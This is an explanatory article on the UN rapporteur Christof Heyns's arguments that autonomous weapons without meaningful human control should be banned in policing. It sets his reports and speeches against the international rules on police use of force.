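# Christof Heyns on autonomous weapons in policing and domestic law enforcement

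## Who was Christof Heyns, and when may police use force?

Christof Heyns (1959–2021) was a South African human rights lawyer who served as the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016. During those years, governments began to discuss weapons that select their own targets, mostly as a problem of war. Heyns shared that worry and later also opposed police use of such weapons, based on older law about when officers may use force.

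Heyns was an academic at the University of Pretoria. His colleagues Bradlow and Viljoen (2021) write in *Christof Heyns (1959–2021)* that he helped to found the university's Centre for Human Rights during the apartheid-era states of emergency, directed it from 1999 to 2006 and was then dean of law until 2010. After his six years as UN expert, he joined the Human Rights Committee, whose 18 independent experts monitor how states comply with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. His term ran from 1 January 2017 to 31 December 2020, according to the United Nations' election notice, *States Parties to International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. He died suddenly in March 2021.

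### What a Special Rapporteur can do

Heyns's full title was Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of member states, appoints such experts. They work unpaid and in a personal capacity for at most six years, and they cannot order a state to do anything. The Center for Global Law and Justice's *Special Procedures* explains that they may write to governments about alleged violations, study a theme, recommend changes and report each year to the Council.

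Special rapporteurs often get no reply to their letters. *Overview of the work done by the Special Rapporteur* (Callamard, 2023) reports that Callamard sent 695 letters during her term as Heyns's successor and that about half drew a reply. Heyns had a lower response rate with a simpler request. For the study of police powers in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2014), he asked every UN member state with a mission in Geneva for its laws on the use of force, and 25 sent them. He collected the rest from public sources, which brought the total to 146 countries.

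The influence of a report of this kind depends on whether others act on it. It can set out the law in a form that a court or a parliament may later adopt, and it can put a subject on the Council's agenda before states have fixed their positions. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) tried to put "lethal autonomous robotics" on the agenda in this way. He asked the Council to call for national moratoria on their testing, production, transfer and use until states had agreed on an international framework. The report was mostly about war, with four short paragraphs on the use of these weapons outside war.

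### One drone, fitted out in different ways

A small drone with a camera and a launcher might fly above a city square while an officer in a van watches the camera feed. If the officer picks out a man in the crowd and presses a button to fire, the drone is a remote-controlled weapon, because nobody is on board but a person decides to fire.

With different software, the officer would only switch the drone on, and its computer would process the camera feed, pick out the man and fire. The drone would then be an autonomous weapons system, a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Heyns took this definition from common usage in 2013, noting that the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch both accepted it. The wider term "unmanned system" covers both versions of the drone.

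The drone's launcher can hold lethal ammunition, such as bullets, or a less-lethal weapon, such as tear gas or an electric-shock device. Less-lethal weapons are meant to stop or disperse people with a lower risk of death than a firearm. Either type can be used with either way of deciding to fire, so an autonomous weapon need not be designed to kill.

The two ways of deciding are harder to separate than the example suggests. If the computer chooses the target but the officer can cancel the shot, engineers say the human is "on the loop". A human who makes the decision is "in the loop", and one who is absent is "out of the loop". Heyns doubted that the power to cancel would always make much difference, since the computer may decide in a fraction of a second and on data the officer cannot inspect. He argued that in such cases the human is out of the loop in practice.

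"Meaningful human control" means that a person has enough knowledge, judgment and power to intervene for the decision to use force to remain their own. Heyns used "*fully* autonomous weapons" to mean systems without such control. How much control is enough remains in dispute. In his 2020 lecture *Assessing the Intersection Between Technology and Human Rights*, Heyns called the definition "the big question".

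### The rules on police force

Heyns cited an estimate that law enforcement officials caused 21,000 of the world's 526,000 violent deaths in 2011, or about one in 25. The main standard for judging which of those killings were lawful is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, a set of 26 rules that a UN congress on crime adopted in Havana in 1990.

The Basic Principles are "soft law", meaning that no state has signed them as a treaty. Heyns argued that they still matter legally because Article 6 of the Covenant, which binds the states that have joined it, forbids the arbitrary taking of life. He read "arbitrary" as contrary to international standards, and the Basic Principles are the most detailed statement of those standards. On this reading, a killing that fails any one of the requirements is arbitrary and breaches the treaty, and the state must show that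 all of them were met. The argument depends heavily on states accepting the Basic Principles as a fair account of the law. Heyns had some evidence that they do, since police experts had helped to develop the principles and both Australia and Brazil had based national guidelines on them.

Lawyers group the requirements in slightly different ways. *Joint report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights to freedom* (Kiai and Heyns, 2016), on the policing of protests, lists five principles: legality, precaution, necessity, proportionality and accountability. Heyns wrote it with Maina Kiai, the UN expert on freedom of assembly.

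Legality means that a published domestic law must authorize the force, and that the law must itself meet international standards. Some of the statutes Heyns collected did not meet them. One let police use lethal weapons to keep demonstrators from passing a barrier, and another allowed killing, in cases of "extreme necessity", to prevent burglary. An officer who shoots under such a statute may have a complete defence under domestic law, but the state has still violated the right to life.

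Necessity and proportionality are easily confused, and an example helps to separate them. Suppose a thief has snatched a bag and is about to climb over a wall. The officer has shouted, cannot run fast enough and has no colleague on the other side. The test of necessity is whether there is any less harmful way to stop the thief, which is a factual question about cause and effect. If there is none, a shot is necessary to make the arrest.

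Proportionality concerns whether the arrest justifies firing a shot at all. Kiai and Heyns called this a value judgment, one that weighs the harm of using force against the good it is expected to do, and no measurement can settle it. Proportionality limits the force police may use even when the task requires more, so they must sometimes let the task fail and the thief get away. Laws that only require police to use no more force than necessary omit this limit, and Heyns found many laws with that gap or a similar one.

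Necessity also requires an immediate threat, which Heyns defined as "a matter of seconds, not hours". Whether force is necessary depends on equipment too, because an officer who carries only a pistol has few milder options. Under the United Nations rules of 1990, governments should therefore give police a range of weapons, including ones that incapacitate without killing. By 2014 Heyns thought this read too much like an endorsement of so-called less-lethal weapons. They sometimes kill, depending on the device, the setting and the health of the person hit, and the industry that sold them largely regulated itself.

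### The "protect life" principle

For lethal force, the law makes the value judgment itself rather than leaving it to the officer. Principle 9 of the Basic Principles has two tiers. Police may fire at a person only to meet a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means would not be enough. They may kill *intentionally*, as when a police marksman aims at the head of a hostage-taker, only where this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Heyns called the second tier the "protect life" principle and summarized it as "a life may be taken intentionally only to save another life". Protecting property, keeping public order or making an arrest does not justify intentional killing. He applied the rule to any weapon designed to kill and likely to do so, including missiles fired from drones.

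Heyns's version is somewhat stricter than the text of Principle 9, which also allows police to shoot to arrest a person who presents a "grave threat to life" and resists, or to prevent that person's escape. Those words seem to cover a gunman who has just killed and is running away, likely to kill again by evening, though he may not pose a threat within seconds. Heyns left out the passage on arrest and escape when he quoted Principle 9 in 2014, and he and Kiai later wrote that police may use firearms only against an imminent threat. Police may not shoot the thief on either reading, because he endangers nobody's life, but hard cases like the gunman's are less settled than Heyns's one line suggests.

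### Before and after the shot

The principle of precaution covers the hours and days before an officer is about to shoot, because by then it may be too late for any good choice. It requires states to plan and equip an operation, and train the people in it, so that force is not needed or, if it is, does as little damage as possible.

The standard case is *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1995. British soldiers had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar in 1988, in the honest but mistaken belief that the three were about to set off a bomb. The Court held that the soldiers' decision to fire did not itself violate the right to life, but that the United Kingdom had violated that right through the way the authorities controlled and organized the operation. They had let the suspects enter Gibraltar and had made too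 little allowance for the chance that their intelligence was wrong.

After police use force, the United Nations rules require officers to report injuries and deaths promptly. The people affected, or their dependants, must have access to an independent process, including a court. Superiors are responsible for unlawful force if they knew or should have known of it and did not try to stop it. An officer who follows the rules by refusing an order to use force must not be punished, and an officer who obeys a plainly unlawful order to shoot cannot use the order as a defence. Heyns treated accountability as part of the right to life. In his view, a state that fails to investigate a death at police hands violates that right even if nobody can prove that the killing was wrong.

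### How war differs

In an armed conflict, by contrast, soldiers may attack enemy combatants because they are members of the opposing forces, even when those combatants are not threatening anyone. Soldiers may attack a combatant who is asleep or eating, but not one who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. They may not attack civilians unless those civilians take a direct part in the fighting.

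"Proportionality" has a different meaning in this law. As Heyns set out in 2013, a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of the attack. This test does not count the life of the enemy soldier under attack, whereas in policing the main consideration is the life of the person the officer is aiming at.

Whether the rules of policing or the rules of war apply depends on whether there is an armed conflict and whether the force is part of it, not on whether a soldier or a police officer uses it. Soldiers with police powers are law enforcement officials under the Basic Principles, and the men who fired in Gibraltar were soldiers. States have an incentive to blur the distinction because the rules of war permit much more force. Heyns saw this danger in drone strikes on suspected terrorists far from any battlefield, and Callamard saw it at borders, where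 militarized agents come to treat migrants as soldiers treat an enemy.

In the 2020 lecture, Heyns described a bearded man with a gun who might be a hunter or an enemy combatant. In war, a soldier may shoot him without warning if he belongs to the enemy's forces, but may not shoot him if he is a hunter. A police officer who meets the same man in peacetime, carrying the gun but not aiming it at anyone, may not shoot him in either case. The officer can keep a distance, call out, ask about the gun, order him to put it down and send for help. Even knowing that he has a violent criminal record does not by itself allow the officer to shoot. If he aims the gun at someone, and nothing milder will stop him in time, the officer may fire.

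## What did Heyns's two UN reports recommend?

Heyns's advice on police robots became stricter between his two main reports on the subject. Heyns (2014), in *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, asked the UN General Assembly to consider whether police use of autonomous weapons could ever be lawful. Eighteen months later, he and Kiai recommended to the Human Rights Council that such weapons be prohibited if they lack meaningful human control. Neither report is mainly about robots. The first discusses them in a chapter that also covers tear gas and rubber bullets, and the second, a guide to handling protests, discusses them in two short passages.

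### Less-lethal weapons and the duty of care

Heyns started with the weapons that police already carried. He welcomed less-lethal weapons in general, but human rights groups had documented many injuries and some deaths, among bystanders as well as protesters, from rubber-coated metal bullets, tear gas, electric-shock projectiles, plastic bullets and water cannon. Even a mild weapon can be deadly in some settings. Tear gas can build up in a closed space or start a stampede, and Heyns thought police should not fire Tasers at people standing on walls.

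He also worried that an officer whose weapon is labelled "less lethal" may stop asking whether the situation calls for that much force. Under human rights law, force must be necessary even when nobody is likely to die, and this rule also applies to a robot that fires only tear gas.

Heyns proposed detailed regulation. Standards would specify how accurate a projectile must be, how hard it may hit, how much electricity a device may deliver and how strong a chemical spray may be. A panel in each country, independent of police and commercial interests, might test each weapon together with its ammunition, sights and instructions, in realistic conditions such as darkness. He had suggested a related idea in a May 2014 speech. States that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons of war are legal, and Heyns suggested that police weapons might one day need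 a similar review. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter on the work of the special rapporteurs, reproduces the speech.

These proposals reflect what Heyns called an underlying theme of much of his work, that better technology brings a higher duty of care. Police who can control and record their use of force more precisely have less excuse for using too much, or for failing to explain afterwards what they did. In another speech, in April 2015, he argued that people hold specialists to a higher standard than others, and that by the same logic a drone whose computer helps the operator pick a target should be more accurate than the operator alone. If it is only as accurate, there is no reason to introduce it.

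On this view, a company that advertises its robot as more precise than an officer has shown only that the robot meets a minimum requirement. But the principle cannot justify a ban by itself, because a good enough machine would satisfy it.

### Two steps away from the officer

Heyns called the growing removal of people from the use of force "depersonalization". He said that remote control first removes the officer from the scene, and autonomy then also removes the officer from the decision to use force.

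He objected to the first step too, though less firmly. When he presented the report in October 2014, he said a remote-controlled drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as using minimum force and helping people in need, according to ICLA's *A drone is not a cop* (2014), a press release on the website of his institute in Pretoria. In the report itself, he wrote that unmanned systems generally cannot capture anyone. This matters for the test of necessity because a drone that can only fire leaves its operator with few milder options.

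The second step raised further doubts about whether a computer could read human intentions well enough to judge how much force a situation permits. Heyns also thought people would see being policed this way as an affront to their dignity, and gave the example of police using unmanned systems against striking mineworkers.

### The products on Heyns's list

Heyns listed products as evidence of the trend. The Skunk Riot Control Copter, from the South African company Desert Wolf, fires dye markers, pepper-spray pellets and plastic bullets. It needs one operator to fly it and another to fire, according to The Independent's *'Riot control drone' that shoots plastic bullets with 'real stopping power'*, and the maker said it had already sold 25 to mining companies. The Skunk is decent evidence that remote-controlled force was reaching private buyers, but it isn't evidence about autonomy.

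Chaotic Moon Studios, a design firm in Texas, had built a drone that fires a dart carrying 80,000 volts. Heyns wrote that the firm was developing it. The firm said that it had built the drone to draw attention to technology outpacing regulation and had no plans to commercialize it, as Marketplace's *Don't tase me, drone* (2014) reported. But its online video came with a note that the drone could go into production quickly for any police or security client, according to Time's *Recently in controversy drone can tase people with 80000 volts*.

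The Shadowhawk, a drone from the American company Vanguard Defense Industries, can carry grenade launchers, a shotgun or a Taser with a range of 100 feet. Heyns's only source for it was Prison Planet, a website of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. He cited RT, the Russian state broadcaster, for the Skunk and the stun drone.

One product on the list comes closer to autonomy. Heyns wrote that a German company, VDI Technologiezentrum, had developed an automatic system that releases tear gas if people ignore a warning and go further into a restricted area. This is the only product on the list for which he cited no source, and in a footnote on the next page he wrote that autonomous weapons were not yet in use. Both statements can be true if nobody had installed the system, or if Heyns regarded it as automatic, the word he used, rather than autonomous. By April 2015 he was telling governments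 that existing systems could release tear gas without human intervention, and he treated them as part of the same problem.

Heyns had said in May 2014 that he took such scenarios from companies' marketing literature. The list shows that firms hoped to sell armed robots to police and security companies. It is weak evidence that police forces were using them, and even weaker evidence that the machines were choosing whom to shoot. That may be enough for a report meant to prompt rules before the weapons arrived.

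### Dropping the word "lethal"

Since May 2014, governments had been discussing "lethal autonomous weapons systems" under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons of war. Heyns had used the word "lethal" himself in 2013, but he dropped it in the General Assembly report. He explained in a footnote that it unduly narrowed the discussion by leaving out less-lethal uses, for example in policing.

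Heyns explained his reasoning more fully in a May 2014 speech. Soldiers who use force against people normally use lethal force, whereas police do so only exceptionally. Rules on lethal weapons alone would therefore not cover most of what a police robot would do. A stun dart can violate a person's right to bodily security even if it kills nobody.

In paragraph 86, Heyns called for "serious consideration" of whether unmanned systems, and autonomous weapons in particular, could be lawful weapons "per se" in law enforcement. If a weapon is unlawful per se, police may never use it, however careful they are; otherwise, only some uses are unlawful. Heyns left the question open for both remote-controlled and autonomous weapons. He asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a group of experts on the legality of the weapons and the limits on their use by police and private security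 firms. He did not call for a ban or repeat his 2013 call for a moratorium. *UN rapporteurs call for ban*, a post by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign group against these weapons, wrongly dates the moratorium call to 2014 as well as 2013.

The October 2014 press release tied Heyns's objection to police losing "meaningful control" over the machines. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* left out that condition, which made him sound opposed to handing any police work to machines. His position had become more definite by April 2015, when he told the CCW meeting that he had proposed a moratorium in 2013 partly to give people, himself included, time to make up their minds. He said the idea of meaningful human control had since given him a way to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable autonomy. He now favoured a ban on fully autonomous weapons, even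 if they could save lives in battle by aiming better than soldiers.

### How the joint report came about

The joint report, which was about policing, repeated this conclusion. In March 2014 the Human Rights Council had passed resolution 25/38, which asked Heyns and Kiai for practical recommendations on managing assemblies, "based on best practices and lessons learned". The two men held four consultations with states and four with civil society, police specialists and others, in Santiago, Pretoria, Istanbul and Geneva. A panel of nine advisers commented throughout. *Joint Statement* (Heyns and Kiai, 2016), their speech to the Council in March 2016, records that 54 states attended the last of the state meetings, that more than 90 experts took part in the others, and that the two men received 37 replies to a questionnaire.

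This process gives the report more weight than one expert's opinion, but attending a consultation does not commit a state to anything. Much of the report's advice, on matters such as police liaison with organizers, draws on long experience. Its advice on autonomous weapons is instead a judgment made in advance, with little practice to learn from, because by Heyns's own account nobody had used them when the Council made its request.

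### Two tests of human control

In paragraph 56 of their joint report, Kiai and Heyns wrote that where police use advanced technology, officers must always stay "personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". In paragraph 67(f), they recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons systems that "require no meaningful human control". They would still allow remote-controlled force, but only "with the greatest caution".

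Each chapter of the report summarizes existing international standards and then makes recommendations. Paragraph 56 is in a summary, so its "must" is a claim about the law at the time. On that view, an officer who let a machine decide when to fire would already be breaking the rules, and the prohibition recommended in paragraph 67(f) would add a rule against the weapon itself. Kiai and Heyns cited rather thin support for paragraph 56: the 2014 report, in which Heyns had mostly asked questions, and a 2015 comment on the right to life by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a regional body.

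Suppose a commander draws a line around a parliament building and switches on a drone that will fire tear gas at anyone who crosses the line in the next two hours. The commander knows the ground, has decided that a breach would justify gas and can switch the drone off. One could call this meaningful human control. In April 2015, Heyns discussed a similar case from war, in which the operator chooses a well-defined area. Some would say that the operator thereby decides on necessity and proportionality. Heyns thought this might be part of the answer, and that the time between switching on and firing would matter too.

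If that argument succeeds, the drone complies with paragraph 67(f) but still violates paragraph 56, because no officer controls the release of gas when a particular person crosses the line. That person may be attacking the building or running from a crush.

Heyns's speech of May 2014 closes most of this gap. He found it hard to see how autonomous weapons could be lawful under human rights law without meaningful human control "over every release of force". If a human must control each release, approving a zone satisfies neither paragraph. But paragraph 67(f) does not include those words, so a government that wanted gas-firing drones around its parliament could rely on the looser text.

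Paragraph 56 has the opposite problem because, read literally, it forbids something Heyns approved of. He imagined police snipers who must all fire at the same instant to save a group of hostages. A computer links their rifles and fires them only when every sniper has a clear shot. Heyns counted this as meaningful human control because a person has chosen each target. "Personally in control" therefore seems to mean that an officer must decide to use force against a particular person in the situation at hand, but may leave the exact timing to a machine.

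The Chaotic Moon drone is a good test of that reading. *Aerial Crime Fighting Drones*, a page on the consumer-trends website Trend Hunter, quotes a company statement describing how the drone works. It sends video of a person to its owner's phone, and the owner chooses whether to detain them. If the owner chooses to, the drone switches to "fully autonomous mode" and stuns the person if necessary. The statement promoted a prototype, but it describes a likely design, in which a human picks the person and the machine decides whether to shock them. That design should fail paragraph 56, because a decision to detain someone is not yet a decision to use force on them. Under paragraph 67(f), the maker could at least argue that the owner's choice was enough control.

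In 2014, Heyns asked whether any unmanned weapon could be lawful in policing. In 2016, he and Kiai gave milder advice on remote control, urging caution without saying what a cautious police force would do differently.

### Protests only, or all policing?

Stop Killer Robots welcomed the joint report as a call to ban fully autonomous weapons in general. The text gives that reading some support, since Kiai and Heyns limited the neighbouring recommendation, on automatic firearms, to "the policing of assemblies" but put no such limit in paragraph 67(f). But the Council had asked them only about assemblies, and in their speech that March they included the prohibition in their advice on equipment for policing assemblies. It is therefore safer here to read the prohibition as covering only the policing of assemblies. Even on that reading it would apply widely, because their definition of an assembly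 includes strikes, sit-ins and processions, and potentially concerts and sports events, whether or not everyone stays peaceful.

The campaigners were right about what Heyns wanted, but his own statements are better evidence of it than the joint report. On 14 April 2016, he told the CCW states that autonomous weapons without meaningful human control should be banned in armed conflict "as well as law enforcement". His last report to the General Assembly, *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2016), again supported a ban on weapons without such control.

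Heyns wrote that last report, although it is dated 2 September 2016, a month after Callamard succeeded him as Special Rapporteur. Callamard (2016), in *Statement by Agnes Callamard*, presented it to the Assembly as "the final report of my predecessor", and the UN library's record also names Heyns. Her speech is a less reliable guide to his views than the report. Heyns had written that several bodies were exploring whether armed drones and autonomous weapons called for new laws, whereas she said that these weapons had "highlighted the necessity of new laws".

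### Why human rights bodies had to act

Heyns thought the existing talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could not produce a ban that covered policing. France, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had all asked in 2013 for the CCW to take up autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Human rights concerns over killer robots* (2014). But the CCW deals with war and, as Heyns reminded its members in 2015, has no mandate over law enforcement. He wrote in 2016 that there would be "a clear protection gap" if the Human Rights Council did not deal with the use of these weapons in policing.

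Heyns wanted the CCW to keep working on the subject. His 2014 UN report on police powers had argued that a lasting solution was less likely if either the disarmament bodies or the human rights bodies handled the matter alone. He feared that the two would otherwise develop conflicting terms and rules for what he saw as one problem. Some governments were open to involving both. At the first CCW meeting, in May 2014, six delegations including Mexico and South Africa noted the relevance of human rights law, and Brazil said that the talks should not stop the Council from acting. Heyns also argued that it was not too early for the Council to act on weapons that nobody was using, because the General Assembly had expressly charged it with helping to prevent violations.

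Heyns accepted that most weapons that are illegal in war are also off limits in law enforcement. Tear gas is an exception, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it as a method of warfare but lets police use it. Tear gas was among the first things companies put on police robots, so the exception supports Heyns's view that policing needs its own rules. Such rules would be hard to secure, because the Council can study and condemn a weapon but cannot bind states to give it up, and the CCW's members can negotiate binding rules only for war.

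Heyns's practical approach to this problem was to ask for an expert group. In his report on police powers, he had suggested that the Council appoint experts on less-lethal weapons. In the General Assembly report, he addressed the request to the High Commissioner and added unmanned systems. He and Kiai repeated it in 2016 with a focus on assemblies. In his last report, dated a month after he left office, he still called for a process for states and civil society to work out how the rules on police force apply to new technology.

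## Why did Heyns think autonomous weapons are worse in policing than in war?

Heyns made his fullest case against autonomous weapons in policing in a law journal article, *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* (Heyns, 2016), which developed a talk he had given at the first CCW meeting in May 2014. He argued that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement, and that they are even more worrying there than in armed conflict. These claims need separate support, because a weapon could be wrong for police without being worse for police than for soldiers.

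Human Rights Watch made a similar case. On the eve of the same meeting, its press release *Keep 'Killer Robots' Out of Policing* (2014) announced a report on the threat these weapons pose to human rights in peacetime as well as in war.

### The argument in steps

Heyns's reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Police officers, unlike soldiers, have a duty to protect the public.
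2. Police may use force only after judging that this person, at this moment, must be stopped and that stopping them is worth the harm.
3. Machines are bad at reading what people intend, and therefore at making that judgment.
4. Force that no human being has decided on offends the dignity of the person it hits, even if it hits the right person.
5. Therefore fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement.

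In the abstract of his 2016 article, Heyns states his conclusion and the duty to protect. He also argues that judgments about using force in policing require more personal involvement than those in war, and that the weapons threaten both dignity and bodily integrity. Bodily integrity covers injury as well as death, so the argument includes less-lethal weapons. Spagnolo (2017), in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement*, cites the article for the view that a machine would struggle with such complex decisions. Heyns gives the fullest defence of the claim that accuracy doesn't remove the offence to dignity in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, published in 2017.

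That later article is about war. If machines are bad at recognizing intentions, that is a problem in war too, and Heyns thought a soldier's dignity was also at stake. The duty to protect the public does set police apart, but it isn't by itself an argument against robots, because it would be a reason to use a machine that protected people better than officers do. The claim that policing is worse therefore depends mostly on the kind of judgment police have to make.

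### Judging one person at a time

In war, commanders may attack people because of the category they belong to. Heyns conceded that autonomous weapons might be rather good at this when the enemy is a regular army and no civilians are near. In *Defending the Boundary*, a Geneva Academy study, Brehm (2017) gives the example of a weapon that fires at anything with the shape and heat signature of an enemy tank. If it covers a small area for a short time, its use is arguably lawful.

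Police have no such category. Brehm writes of a duty to "individuate" force, which means that force must be justified against each person in the circumstances of the moment. A man is not a lawful target just because he has a conviction for violence and is walking towards a police station. Whoever fires must reasonably believe that the man is about to kill or seriously injure someone, even if not firing lets him escape.

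Brehm draws on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Several, which arose from shootings along the buffer zone that divides Cyprus, indicate that authorities must assess whether lethal force is absolutely necessary even when a person has ignored a warning, seems to have a weapon or is wearing the other side's uniform. In another case, a boy, Erkan Erol, lost a leg after following his sheep into a minefield around a Turkish security post. The security forces had put up a fence and warning signs and had told the villagers about the mines. The Court found these measures clearly insufficient and held that Turkey had violated the boy's right to life.

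The Erol case doesn't settle the matter, because a landmine is much cruder than a robot that can tell a shepherd boy from a gunman. Brehm answers that everyone has the right to life, not only the innocent. Even if a machine sorted people into categories perfectly, that would not establish that force against one of them was necessary at that moment.

Heyns also objected, in a passage of the 2016 article that Brehm quotes, that an algorithm determines the use of force in advance, "on the basis of hypotheticals", at a time when no emergency compels anyone to decide. In 2017 he compared this to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature requires judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. Many lawyers think such laws violate the right to life because judges cannot consider whether a lesser punishment would be enough.

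He also cited a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court overturned a law that allowed hijacked airliners to be shot down. That parallel is weaker because the law still left a minister to decide during each hijacking whether to shoot.

Heyns asked for human control over every release of force in policing but accepted looser control in war, where he wanted human deliberation somewhere in the chain of decisions behind an attack, though not necessarily before every shot. Brehm makes nearly the same distinction. She wants a person actively engaged in every use of force outside the conduct of hostilities, and constant or at least frequent human control over each attack within it.

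### A tear-gas barrier

One product on Heyns's 2014 list released tear gas at people who ignored a warning. The Intercept's *Specter of Drones Firing Tear Gas on Crowds Worries Human Rights Group* (2015) described similar devices, including an automatic tear-gas machine triggered by a potential robbery and another that releases gas into prisons to herd prisoners.

Suppose that during a strike, police protect a waterworks with a line of sensors and a gas launcher. When someone crosses the line, a loudspeaker orders them back, and if they keep walking for ten seconds, the launcher fires. A woman crosses and keeps walking. She may want to wreck the pumps, but she may also be deaf, or looking for her son.

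An officer at the gate can step in front of her, point, take her arm or wait to see what she does. Gas is necessary only if none of this would stop her. The officer must then judge whether stopping her is worth the harm, which depends on what she could do to the pumps, how healthy she looks and who is standing downwind. If the officer gets it wrong, investigators can ask why, and a court can punish the officer if the answer isn't good enough.

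An officer working from a screen across town can still talk to the woman at the gate, zoom in, hold fire and weigh the harm, though with less to go on. But the officer can't take her arm. Gas may be the mildest option only because the police sent nobody to the gate, and the Gibraltar case suggests that a state is responsible for such planning. Accountability may improve, because the system can record what the officer saw and did.

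With nobody at the screen, the system treats ten seconds of walking as proof that nothing milder than gas would work. Whoever set the rule decided that every crossing justified gas, without knowing anything about this woman. The commander can defend the rule afterwards and the manufacturer can explain the sensors, but nobody can explain why she in particular needed to be gassed, because nobody decided that she did. In October 2014, Heyns asked who would be responsible when things go wrong, according to *Police Use of Drones May Threaten Human Rights* (Common Dreams, 2014).

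Full autonomy removes the person who would answer for the individual decision, but the woman could still sue the state. Human rights law holds the state responsible for what its weapons do, even where, as in Gibraltar, the decision to fire was not itself a violation.

The Cyprus rulings concerned lethal force, but they may also apply to tear gas. Brehm points out that the European Court has recognized that tear gas can kill, though it rarely does. In a 2014 case about a demonstrator killed by a gas grenade, the judges called the same act both "lethal" and "potentially lethal" force. She concludes that a weapon needs the same human control whether or not it is labelled lethal, because the legality of using it depends on the person, the place and the effects.

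The dose also matters. *Tear gassing by remote control*, a report on such devices, notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention limits the types and quantities of gas that police may use. A launcher that always fires the same amount can't adjust for whether the target is one woman in the open or a packed gateway.

### When people stay in control

In the 2016 article, Heyns argued that machine autonomy can enhance human autonomy when people keep meaningful control, because it helps them carry out their own decisions. His example, which Brehm quotes, is a hostage-taker who comes into view for a split second. A human marksman may be too slow, but a weapon with facial recognition could fire in time. As with the linked sniper rifles, people have already chosen the target, and the machine only determines when to fire.

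Brehm leaves open whether such a weapon could be lawful. It would have to work in a very small area and for a very short time, under constant supervision, and with a guarantee that it would not shoot the man's brother or a hostage he had forced to carry a gun.

More control also brings more responsibility, in line with Heyns's higher duty of care. In his 2017 article, he argued that weapons should meet a higher standard than the average soldier, partly because soldiers are judged mostly by other soldiers, who forgive a lot. The same reasoning applies to police forces that investigate themselves. At the waterworks, software that spots the woman's hearing aid would help the operator decide well and remove the excuse that nobody could have known.

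Heyns's doubts about an operator's power to cancel a shot also apply here. Ten seconds may be enough for the operator to think about one woman, but not about forty people who cross at once.

### A robot has nothing to fear

Supporters of military robots often say that a machine won't shoot out of fear, fatigue or revenge. Heyns accepted much of this. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot first to survive, while a robot can move closer and fire only if fired upon. The same argument seems to apply to police officers who shoot because they wrongly think their lives are in danger.

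In policing, though, the lack of danger also removes most of the justification for a robot to fire. An officer may shoot to save their own life, but a robot is only property, and the "protect life" principle forbids killing to save property. Brehm likewise notes that taking human agents out of danger removes a key justification for deadly force.

A police robot doesn't put an officer in danger, so it could use lethal force only to protect other people, which would be a real gain. But a remote-controlled robot offers the same gain because its operator is also out of danger, so the argument supports keeping officers at a distance but doesn't support full autonomy.

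Heyns also thought feelings sometimes save lives. In December 1943, the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety when he could have shot it down. A machine set to use all the force the law allows would have fired. Engineers could program more restraint, but Heyns suspected weapons buyers might not ask for it.

### If machines judge better than officers

Technical progress most threatens the premise about reading intentions. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey relies on it heavily in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). She finds the limits of machines the most convincing ground for a ban, and she saw no good reason to expect that anyone could program or train a machine to understand what is morally acceptable. But AI systems have become far more capable since she wrote this in 2018, and a permanent ban shouldn't rest on such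 a forecast.

Heyns expected machines to target lawfully in more and more cases. He imagined a kind of Turing test in which experts try to tell from the results whether a human or a machine chose the targets. Passing it would show that machines can do the job, but not whether they should. The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law* similarly accepts that the weapons could obey the rules of war, but still reserves for people the decisions that involve conflicting values.

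If the waterworks system recognizes a deaf woman or a worried mother more reliably than a tired officer does, the premise about poor judgment no longer holds, and the duty to protect the public becomes a reason to use the machine. Two premises remain. The first is that the law requires a judgment about the particular person at that moment, which Heyns thought only a human could make. The second is that using force without a human decision offends dignity.

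The objection to deciding in advance fits the ten-second rule well, but a system that weighs the scene as it unfolds is arguably judging the woman there and then. Heyns replied that a machine is outside human control to the extent that nobody can foresee what it will do. So either the system is predictable and someone made the decision before the woman arrived, or it is unpredictable and nobody controls the decision. Police officers are unpredictable too, but an officer is a moral agent whom others can blame and punish, and much of Heyns's case comes to depend on that difference.

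Heyns admitted that people might die because of a ban. He replied that human rights law already accepts such losses, since it forbids torture and limits mass surveillance even where they would save lives. The comparison with torture is not very close. Torture wrongs its victim whatever the outcome, whereas an accurate police robot would use force that an officer could lawfully have used on the same person. The people who would die because of the ban also have a right to life. Heyns showed that saving lives doesn't automatically rule out a ban, but he didn't show that dignity should prevail in this case.

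His argument about misuse is stronger. He wrote that a ban on anti-personnel mines makes sense even though someone could lay one lawfully in a particular case, because the risk of abuse is so high. This argument applies especially to policing. A government that wants to crush a protest unlawfully needs officers who will obey, and some may refuse. If it had enough autonomous weapons, it would need far fewer officers.

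### Is dignity too vague?

Heyns used "dignity" to cover several concerns. One is that the person under attack becomes an object to be destroyed, with no hope of appealing to anyone's mercy. Another is that the people in whose name the machine fires lose the chance to act as moral agents.

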